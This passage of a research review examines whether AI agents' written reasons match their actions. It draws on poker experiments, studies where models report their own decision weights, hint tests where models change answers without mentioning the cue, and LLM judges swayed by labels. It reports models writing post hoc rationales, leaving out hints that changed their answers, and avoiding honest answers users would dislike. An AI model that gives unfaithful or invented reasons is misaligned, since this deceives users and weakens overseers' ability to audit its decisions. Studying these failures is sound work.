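Some of the agents had to write out their reasoning, then a line such as "DECISION: call", and finally the structured command that the simulator carried out. Wang used two programs to find the stated decision. One read the decision line, and the other took the last phrase in the reasoning such as "should raise".

| Model | Action contradicts decision found in free text | Responses with a readable phrase | Action contradicts decision line | Responses with a readable line |
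|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The agents almost always did what they said they would do on the decision line. The much higher contradiction rates come largely from the free-text program misreading what the agents wrote. For example, if an agent writes "It's best to raise here. With a weaker hand I should call" and then raises, the program records "call" as the stated decision and reports a contradiction that doesn't exist.

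The low rates also have limits. DeepSeek-Reasoner often stopped before writing its decision line, so its 1.4% covers only 62% of its responses. The model also writes the decision line just before the command, so it can make them match by doing little more than copying. A match shows that the line is a good guide to the action, but not that the reasons above it led to that action.

Misreading can distort other studies of faithfulness. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a model that checked explanations had difficulty ranking factors described with words like "slightly" and "marginally", and so reported faults in explanations that were arguably faithful. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 reasoning traces, all from cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The share that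 counted as acknowledging the hint was 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6%, depending on the method. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first of twelve by one method and seventh by another. The results differed partly because some methods counted any mention of the hint, while the strictest counted only traces that presented it as a reason for the answer.

An earlier poker study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also reported a gap between words and actions. A language model scored how well reasoning matched action, and the averages ranged from 1.53 to 1.88 out of 2. In one case, a small model described folding as the best choice and then raised. A single score can't show at which step such contradictions arise.

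### Decisions that contradict the stated rule

To examine the earlier step, Wang had agents write four labelled lines before each command: their estimate of equity, the pot odds, the rule and the decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 1,928 readable responses, and 62.1% of its decisions matched the reference action. Of the 731 that didn't, 653 had all four lines, and Wang sorted these by what had gone wrong. A smaller set from DeepSeek-Reasoner gave a different pattern:

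| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision contradicts the agent's own stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku's decision contradicted its stated rule 218 times, in 11.3% of all its readable decisions, compared with 3.1% of DeepSeek's. Wang describes this check as independent of the reference action because it compares the agent's decision with the agent's own rule. Each comparison is independent, but the breakdown covers only decisions that missed the reference action, so it would leave out any that broke the stated rule but matched the reference.

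In 99.5% of Haiku's contradictions, the rule implied a raise and the agent did something more cautious. The stated equity averaged 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so these weren't near misses. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare the numbers would err in both directions. But that depends on how often the rule implied a raise. A missed raise can only be a more cautious action, so if the rule nearly always implied a raise, nearly every error would be on the cautious side, whatever its cause. Wang doesn't report how often it did, but the figure may be high, because when there is no bet to match, the pot odds are zero and the rule implies a raise with any equity above 0.05.

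Other agents have worked out the right answer and then not used it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked a model to choose among buttons with unknown payouts, using a formula that gives extra credit to rarely tried buttons. The model identified the right button in 87% of its rationales. In those cases, it still pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time, and the button it had identified as right only 21% of the time.

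Newer models have the same problem, and they don't always err towards caution. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models order stock for an importer over 26 simulated weeks, with separate fields for the rationale, quantity, route and supplier. The models named 84% to 88% of the hidden disruptions, usually within a week, but two of the four still did worse on average than a simple reordering rule that ignored every warning sign. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had empty shelves but ordered nothing because 104 units were on their way, although they were stuck behind port congestion that it had diagnosed. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure but bought so much protection that the costs outlasted the closure.

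### The rule or the hedge

Wang prints one of Haiku's contradictions in full. The agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, as they would be for a 10-chip call into a pot of 50 (10 ÷ 60). It correctly stated the rule, which set the threshold for a raise at 0.217 (0.167 + 0.05). Although its equity was well above that, the agent called. It explained that calling would be profitable on average, but that the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents" didn't justify a raise.

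The rule implies a different decision, so it can't have settled this one by itself. The hedge about marginal strength may be the real basis. Pot odds tell a player whether to call or fold but don't by themselves give a reason to raise, so a model that had learned some poker advice might well override this rule.

But the agent may also have called out of habit and then given a plausible reason for it. The hedge comes after the decision line in the printed log, so the written hedge can't have influenced the decision, although the same consideration could have affected the network's earlier computation.

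The rule line is also weak evidence, because the prompt specified its wording and an agent can copy a rule without using it. When Wang put a similar rule in the prompt but didn't ask for written steps, Haiku matched the reference action 54.6% of the time, compared with 53.1% without a rule.

Comparing the lines shows that the rule and the decision conflict, so the agent didn't simply follow the rule, but it can't show what the agent did follow. Agreement would prove even less. Haiku could have written "raise" only because it held an ace, and all four lines would still have been consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue more generally that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model may produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes. They apply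 this criticism even to tests that edit the input and compare the outputs.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends those tests. If changing an input changes the output, the output depended on that input, so the test shows something about how the model reached it. For the poker hand, experimenters could keep the cards and raise the cost of calling until the pot odds reached 0.50. An agent that used the numbers should then fold, while one that went only by the look of its hand would still call. Experimenters could also deal a stronger-looking hand while keeping the equity and pot odds the same. If the agent then raised, the hedge would be more credible.

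Wang tested a second version of the prompt that told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, add no caveats and raise whenever the rule required it. Contradictions fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. The drop shows that Haiku could follow the rule more often than it had. Wang concludes that hedging is partly responsible for the contradictions, but the new prompt both banned caveats and ordered the raise, and the order alone could have produced the extra raises. Testing each instruction separately would show whether the ban on caveats mattered.

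Another approach is to replace an agent's written reasoning and see whether its action changes. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to avoid moving locked files. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases when given reasoning written for a version of the task in which the file was unlocked. Okcu, Wang and colleagues found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) that actions in a grid puzzle also followed reasoning taken from other decisions. Written reasoning can therefore influence what an agent does.

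A similar test in poker would put the hedge before the decision line in some hands and neutral text of the same length in others. The neutral text is needed because removing the reasoning altogether also disrupts the model's usual format. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that this disruption exaggerates the reasoning's influence, which was real but modest after controlling for the format.

### Rationales rewritten to fit the action

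Some systems produce contradictions by design. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied groups of agents that decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Each agent, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, wrote an answer and a one-sentence reason. The experimenters' software chose the action separately, by adjusting the probabilities the model gave to the two options and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. If dismissal had a 60% chance, the agent could write a case for dismissing the alert and still escalate it 40% of the time.

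When agents could see each other's rationales, honest agents (those not planted to push for dismissal) contradicted the argument they had just given in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The software discarded those arguments. In 11.0% of decisions, the model wrote a new rationale to fit the action, and in the other 16.2% the rationale stayed blank. When rationales were hidden, only 3.3% of decisions contradicted them. Contradictions are most likely when the two options are about equally probable, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that visibility made the agents less sincere.

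Magistrali and Shani call the replacements "post hoc justifications". Each one fits its action, so a consistency check would pass them all, but none can be the reason for the action because a random draw had already chosen it. The faithful explanation would be that the model favored one action and the draw selected another. The 27.2% figure is also weak evidence of whether the model would have acted on its own words, since the draw determined the action.

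Training can have a similar effect. To improve their poker agents, Dai and colleagues took actions from a solver, a program that computes near-optimal play, and had a language model write professional-sounding reasoning for them. They then trained an agent, ToolPoker, on these examples and let it consult the solver during play. Its reasoning scored almost perfectly for consistency. The solver supplies the figures ToolPoker quotes, so they may be right, but the prose imitates how a professional would justify the move and doesn't describe how the solver found it.

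### A decision field and separate inputs

Wang recommends asking agents to state their conclusion in a form a machine can check, so that nobody has to infer it from prose. The poker example shows that the inputs also need their own fields. If Haiku had written only that a call was profitable with a marginal hand, no one would have noticed the broken rule.

| Field | In the example | What software can check |
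|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Equity 0.42, pot odds 0.167 | Both numbers, from the cards and bets |
| Rule | Raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds | Whether it matches the agent's instructions |
| Result of the rule | Raise | The calculation |
| Decision | Call | Whether it matches the rule's result and the command |
| Reason for an exception | Marginal strength against several opponents | Only whether the agent gave one |

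Software can fill in the third row and copy the decision into the command, which would remove the last 1% or so of mismatches between the two. It should also keep a record of any rationale it discards. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions made under written rules, similarly requires the submitted decision to agree with the one in the reasoning, and a correct answer doesn't make up for a missing step. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets a stricter standard for decision records. A reader should be able to derive the decision again and challenge it, and what the record says about the decision must be true.

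The exception field is the weak point because a model will supply a reason whenever one is required. When the rule is meant to be binding, it is safer not to let the model decide. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which the model only reads the inputs and reports them in a fixed format, and explicit rules make the decision. A poker agent built this way would have raised, and its stated reason, that 0.42 is above 0.217, would have been the actual one.

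## Models asked to report decision weights that the experimenters know

The poker experiments could show that a stated rule hadn't determined a decision, but they couldn't show what had, because nobody knew how the model weighed its cards. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training new preferences into OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They then measured those preferences from the models' choices and asked the models to report them as numbers.

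### From random weights to a scored report

The experiment had six steps:

1. The experimenters drew up 100 fictional agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chooses between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option has five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.
2. They gave each agent five random weights between −100 and +100. A negative weight means the agent wants less of that attribute.
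3. A formula turned the weights into choices. As with a loan score, it multiplies each attribute's value, rescaled by its range, by the weight and adds up the results. The agent picks the option with the higher score.
4. They fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further, on 50 choices per agent. The examples contained the options and the choice, but never the weights.
5. Each fine-tuned model made 50 new choices per agent. From these, the experimenters estimated the weights the model was now using. They used logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict a series of either-or choices.
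6. In separate conversations, they showed the model further pairs of options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without revealing its choice. They averaged ten such reports per agent.

The model can't guess its decision weights from common sense because they are random. Macbeth, for example, is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Using separate conversations also prevents the model from inferring the weights by rereading its choices.

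### One choice between two flats

Suppose a model has learned these invented weights for Macbeth:

| Attribute and range | Flat A | Flat B | A minus B, as a share of the range | Weight in use | Points in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (50–150 m²) | 90 | 110 | −0.2 | +60 | −12 |
| Ceiling height (2.4–3.4 m) | 2.6 | 3.2 | −0.6 | −80 | +48 |
| Daylight (0–10 hours) | 7 | 4 | +0.3 | +20 | +6 |
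| Street noise (30–80 dB) | 60 | 40 | +0.4 | −50 | −20 |
| Walk to the shops (0–20 min) | 4 | 14 | −0.5 | −10 | +5 |
| Total | | | | | +27 |

The model picks flat A, mainly for its low ceilings. Here are two reports it might give:

| Attribute | Weight in use | Accurate report | Inaccurate report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +60 | +50 | +50 |
| Ceiling height | −80 | −70 | 0 |
| Daylight | +20 | +30 | +80 |
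| Street noise | −50 | −40 | −40 |
| Walk to the shops | −10 | −20 | −75 |
| Correlation with the weights in use | | .98 | .54 |
| Points in favour of A | | +35 | +35.5 |

Both reports lead to flat A by almost the same margin, so this choice can't show which is accurate. The inaccurate report attributes the choice to the short walk and the daylight, and gives the ceilings no weight. It sounds more sensible than the accurate one, since few people want low ceilings.

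### How accurate the reports were

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Plunkett and colleagues report these correlations:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random target weights and weights in use | .84 | .87 |
| Weights in use and the model's reports | .54 | .50 |
| Weights in use and reports from the original model, without fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
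| Weights in use and reports, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Native preferences and reports, before that training | .46 | .40 |
| Native preferences and reports, after that training | .71 | .70 |

The original models could only guess how Macbeth chooses, and their guesses were nearly useless. The fine-tuned models' reports therefore included something those models had learned from the example choices.

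To improve the reports, the experimenters fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for half of the agents, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. A third experiment used 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, whose preferences the experimenters had not trained into the models. The models had to rely on their own idea of what each agent would like. Training on accurate reports also improved their descriptions of these native preferences.

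The third experiment is important because most of a real agent's preferences don't come from an experimenter. But it is weaker evidence that the models have access to their own decision weights. Common sense about Jean Valjean could guide both the choice and the report, so the two could agree even if the model had no access to how it chose.

Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to use the response scale. The prompt asks "how heavily" the model weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, but doesn't explain what a negative number means. A model that counts noise heavily against an option could reasonably answer +80. Correct examples would teach it to answer −80, which would raise the correlation without improving its knowledge of the weights. Comparing the absolute values of the reported and actual weights would show how much of the gain this explains.

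### What a correlation of .54 means for one rationale

Squaring the correlation of .54 gives .29, so the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. As a rough guide, if the weights and reports were normally distributed, a report would correctly identify which of two attributes had the higher weight 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for a model trained to a correlation of .74. At .54, a report would also give the wrong sign about one time in three.

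The reported sizes of the weights are no more reliable than their order. For random weights between −100 and +100, someone who always guessed the average would typically be wrong by about 58 points. Using the report to estimate a weight would only reduce that error to about 49 points. Reports like these are informative across hundreds of decisions, for example to a developer who wants to know which attributes to investigate, but a person who reads only one can't rely on its order or its sizes.

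A single rationale may be even less accurate, because the published figures average ten reports per agent. But the regression estimates each agent's weights from only 50 choices, and errors in those estimates make the reports seem less accurate than they are.

Even perfectly reported weights wouldn't fully explain one decision, because the effect of each attribute depends on its weight multiplied by the difference between the options. Macbeth gives floor area a weight of +60, but floor area moves the score by only 12 points because the flats are similar in size. Similarly, a credit applicant's reason codes depend on the comparison group.

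People also report their decision weights imperfectly. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about .80.

### Whether the report depends on the weights

A report can be accurate without coming from the process that makes the choice. While learning Macbeth's choices, a model might also store a separate fact, such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", and later repeat it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use "causal bypassing" for cases like this, in which training produces an accurate report by a route that avoids the process it describes. If later training changed how the model chose flats but not the stored fact, the model would give an outdated report just as confidently.

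Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the 2025 experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but agree that it can't rule out that the models are reporting a stored fact. They add that it tests stable traits, not the computation behind any single decision. A user who asks "why this flat?" is asking about a single decision.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of openly available models, so that they could examine the networks' internals. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. Two smaller models ended up with reports that were negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has fully explained why.

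In a separate run with the largest model, accurate choices came well before accurate reports:

| Saved copy of the model | Choices match the target weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

An owner who had used both copies would have noticed little difference in the choices, though only the later copy described them accurately.

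Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and estimated which of the newly trained parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the inaccurate ones. This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report can share a cause with the decision. However, the two groups' scores overlap, so they can't establish whether a single model reports accurately, and some accurate reporters with low scores may be repeating a stored fact.

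Models do worse when asked about their current computation. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight openly available models and asked them whether anyone had done so. None answered better than chance, although the information needed was present inside the models. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because detecting interference is a different task from describing a preference, but it does suggest that a model can describe a lasting preference without being able to observe itself using it.

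### Stated and revealed reasons in newer models

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models by comparing the general principles models endorsed with their choices in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that those choices were hypothetical too. They had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out, and found that the models avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't welcome. Macbeth's flats are also hypothetical, and an agent that has to act on its choice may weigh the options differently.

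Plunkett and colleagues asked for reports separately from decisions, whereas most agents give a choice and a reason together. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked four newer models, including GPT-5-mini, for both at once. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each with four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. A regression fitted to one set of choices correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices in a new set. The attribute the models named matched the main driver in the regression only 61.0% of the time.

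For the 61.0% figure, the main driver is the attribute that best supports the *predicted* choice, so a sensible reason for the actual choice counts as wrong whenever the prediction fails. This makes the models look worse than they are. But often only one or two of the four attributes favour the chosen option, so even a random pick among those would often match.

Measured against the actual choice, disagreement was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest in weight, and 11.0% in the quarter where one attribute most clearly drove the choice. So many of the mismatches are close calls where either attribute would be a fair answer. The 11.0% is more worrying because those cases had the clearest answer.

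Freedman and Toni also checked which attribute had more effect in 314 cases where the regression and the model picked different ones. Removing the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, and removing the model's changed it in 36.0%. Some choices would have changed anyway, since the models didn't always repeat a choice when given the same problem again. Even so, the regression was better at identifying which attribute mattered. Letting the model think before answering improved the match between its report and the regression for three of the four models.

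Stated reasons can also leave out a factor. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, recommend one of five invented hotels with randomly assigned features. For each model, they ranked the features by how often the model mentioned them and by how much the features affected its recommendations. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from .59 to .85 across models.

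The models almost never gave a hotel's place in the list as a reason, yet listing a hotel first had about the same effect as cutting its price by $12 a night. For one model, first place raised the chance of a recommendation by about 26 percentage points. These real models showed the same fault as the dishwasher agent on Tuesday night. One model also mentioned the hotel's brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand had little influence across the twelve models. These results combine thousands of choices, so they show which reasons to distrust in general but not which individual reasons were false.

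The mismatch matters more when the weights concern serious errors. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how models, including GPT-5, traded off missed illnesses against false alarms. If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the model has to decide either way, it should diagnose illness whenever the probability is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose a model states that ratio but acts as if a missed illness were only three times as bad. Its real threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%, so it will tell a patient with a 15% chance of illness that they are healthy. All the models had difficulty describing the trade-off that explained their decisions. They also had difficulty adopting one that the user specified, so an agent may not use the weights stated in its prompt.

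The size of any such gap depends partly on which answers the models are allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in 24 models. For one Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about .2 to .7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" while stating its preferences. When models could also answer that way in the scenarios used to reveal their preferences, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few clear choices remained from which to rank the values. A single published correlation is therefore not a fixed property of a model.

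### Training a model to mention what it knows

A model that correctly reports its weights when asked may still leave them out of an ordinary explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately in two small models, inserting words into questions and recording whether the answer changed. Supervised training, in which a model imitates correct examples, taught the models to predict whether an insertion would change their own answer. The correlation rose from near zero to over .66, but the models still had difficulty mentioning the influential words in their explanations.

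Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, worked better. Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning the inserted words in an explanation when those words had changed the answer, and for omitting them when they hadn't. The correlation between the words' influence on the answer and their mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as .664, and the improvement held on new sets of questions. The improvement carried over from random words to a user's stated opinion in only one of the models, and only weakly. A developer who trained an energy agent to report the influence of prices therefore couldn't assume that it would also report the influence of list order.

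## Decisions changed by a cue that the explanation leaves out

Experimenters can test whether a model's explanations leave out an influence by adding one themselves, without knowing how the model weighs everything else. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue, such as a note that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the cue probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

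### Counting the omissions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with and without the professor's opinion, which always favours C. These results are invented:

| Effect of adding the cue | Questions | Explanations that give the cue as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model kept an answer other than C | 60 | 0 |
| The model had already answered C | 12 | 3 |
| The model changed to an answer other than C | 3 | 0 |
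| The model changed to C | 25 | 10 |

The model acknowledged the cue in 10 of the 25 answers that changed to C, a rate of 40%. The rate excludes the other questions. In the 60 cases where the model kept another answer, it didn't follow the professor, so an explanation that leaves the professor out may be accurate. The experiment found 15 omissions in 100 explanations, so the 40% rate doesn't mean that 60% of all the model's explanations are false.

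Some answers change by chance. If two answers changed to C when the plain question was asked again, about two of the 25 changes probably had nothing to do with the professor.

A high rate isn't enough to show faithfulness, because a model that credited the professor every time would score 100%. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Anthropic's Opus always attributed its verdict to the user's stated opinion, even when that opinion had made no difference. Its explanations were therefore no better than chance at showing when the opinion had mattered. To count how often a model wrongly credits a cue, experimenters also need the questions where the cue didn't change the answer.

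### Hints that reasoning models leave out

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that the models often picked that position in new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. Turpin and colleagues also found that models gave answers that matched social stereotypes and gave other reasons for them.

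Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer, with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, then used the same six categories on 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. These tests produced the reasoning traces that Young used to compare ways of measuring faithfulness. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the acknowledgement rate depended on the hint:

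| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models mentioned rule-breaking more often than social pressure. The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed only 186 answers, too few to include in the comparison. The faithfulness rate for the professor hint is especially uncertain. A second method, which counted a trace as faithful if it contained phrases such as "professor said", gave a rate of 97.3%.

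Most users never read the trace, so Young also searched the traces and the final answers for keywords connected with each hint. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Trace acknowledges the hint, according to the judge | Keywords in the trace | Keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
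| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though they may just be writing short answers. Either way, the user learns nothing about the hint. A decision agent's rationale is closer to the final answer than to the trace, so the last column is more relevant.

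DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 74.8% isn't good evidence of progress. Young used more explicit hints than Chen and colleagues did and judged responses by a broader definition, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two studies.

Decision agents usually get their information through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested how that affects disclosure in 15 open models, some much larger and newer than Young's. They placed a user's preference, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails or notes. They then checked whether the models recorded in their traces a decision to tailor the answer to that preference. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the preference came through a tool. The gap ranged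 from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

Gema and colleagues also calculate how often a model follows a preference without recording it:

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If a model follows the preference in half its answers and records the decision in 60% of those, 20% of all its answers follow the preference without recording the decision. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in only seven of the 15 models. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Testing a household agent only with cues typed by the owner would therefore probably overstate how open its reasoning is.

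Obvious hints now change few of the strongest models' answers, so the test has few cases to count. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 report that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness. Subtler cues still change answers, though. For example, list order affects which hotels models recommend.

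### A label that changes a judge's verdict

Developers often use language models as judges, for example to choose the better of two summaries and give a short reason. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether labels unrelated to the summaries' quality change the verdict and the reason.

In the main tests, one language model wrote both summaries of each document, so neither had a clear advantage. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The experimenters labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of a traditional program that extracts sentences from the document. Five small models each made 1,000 comparisons under these conditions:

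- no labels
- the labels just described
- the same labels swapped
- "placebo" badges that looked credible but carried no information
- swapped labels, which the experimenters corrected before asking for a new verdict

| Judge | Chose summary 1, no labels | Chose summary 1, labelled as a language model's | Chose summary 1, placebo badges | Changed verdict after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
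| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 960 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

The judges split almost evenly without labels, but three of them picked the summary labelled "language model" every time when labels were shown. Tapwal and colleagues measure the label's effect as the rise in the share of verdicts for the summary it favours. For Mistral, that share rose from 55% to 100%, or by 45 percentage points. They then divide this rise by the total movement between verdicts, including any towards a tie or the other summary. Mistral scores 45 ÷ 45 = 1 because all its movement was towards the favoured summary.

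The result for swapped labels is unclear. Tapwal and colleagues say in one passage that the judges followed the misleading label and in another that they moved away from it. The reversals after the correction suggest that the judges had followed the label, but some may have changed their verdict simply because someone corrected them. Confirming the labels instead of correcting them would have tested that.

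To study the reasons separately, the experimenters took the cases in which the labels left the verdict unchanged. They turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the explanation the same judge gave without labels:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

Identical explanations have a distance of 0, and the maximum is 1. The reported averages, between 0.75 and 0.81, are hard to believe. A distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, so two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts would have to be close to opposites. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure that Tapwal and colleagues also define.

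They also scored how often an explanation was closer in meaning to the favoured label than to the other. Mistral scored about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the rest 0.10 or less. An explanation unrelated to the labels could still be closer to either one, so these scores mean little without a score from the unlabelled condition to compare them with.

A test with padded text gives clearer evidence about the reasons. When the experimenters added redundant sentences to one summary, 4% to 11% of verdicts moved towards that summary, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding. For example, a judge might praise the longer summary for its detail.

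Tapwal and colleagues didn't count how often the judges cited the label as a reason, so their study has no acknowledgement rate to compare with Young's. It does show that labels can determine which of two similar texts a judge picks. If a judge always picked the summary labelled "language model" but wrote only about accuracy and fluency, its explanation would leave out the main cause of its choice.

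Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding increased the labels' effect, from 45 points to 71 for Mistral. A stricter procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, then scored the summaries using only those notes, and gave its verdict last. Judges using this method declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons, with or without labels, and changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts after the correction. The basic judges could also declare a tie but never did. Because the summaries in each pair were nearly equal, these results can't show whether the notes would lead a judge to the better summary when there is one. Hiding the labels is simpler when the judge doesn't need them.

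### When an omission isn't a false reason

Suppose the dishwasher agent goes down a list of free times and takes the first one that costs less than 12 cents. It explains that "electricity is cheap at 02:45". The price is part of the reason, since the agent would have rejected that time at 30 cents. But several of the free times cost less than 12 cents, and the agent took 02:45 because it was the first of them on the list. The explanation is true but leaves out the order of the list.

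Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-cue tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. They gave hints to three small models. When a hint changed an answer, the model's written reasoning left it out at least 80% of the time. They then replaced the reasoning that omitted the hint with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed again, and in one setting 60% did. The models had relied on their written reasoning even though it didn't mention the hint. For example, a hint that a professor favors C might lead a model to write an argument for C, and that argument might then lead it to answer C.

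Zaman and Srivastava also had the models explain each answer many times. For Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model left the professor out for lack of space. But a user normally gets one explanation, and an independent 13% chance of a mention in each would be enough to produce an 89% chance of at least one in 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶). When the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answer, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

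Some explanations that leave out a cue also give false reasons. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem in which the prompt included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8, the value it needed to reach 4. Researchers who traced the model's internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint.

Barez and colleagues expect an explanation to include every critical cause, though not every computation. By that standard, an explanation should include any cue that reverses the decision.

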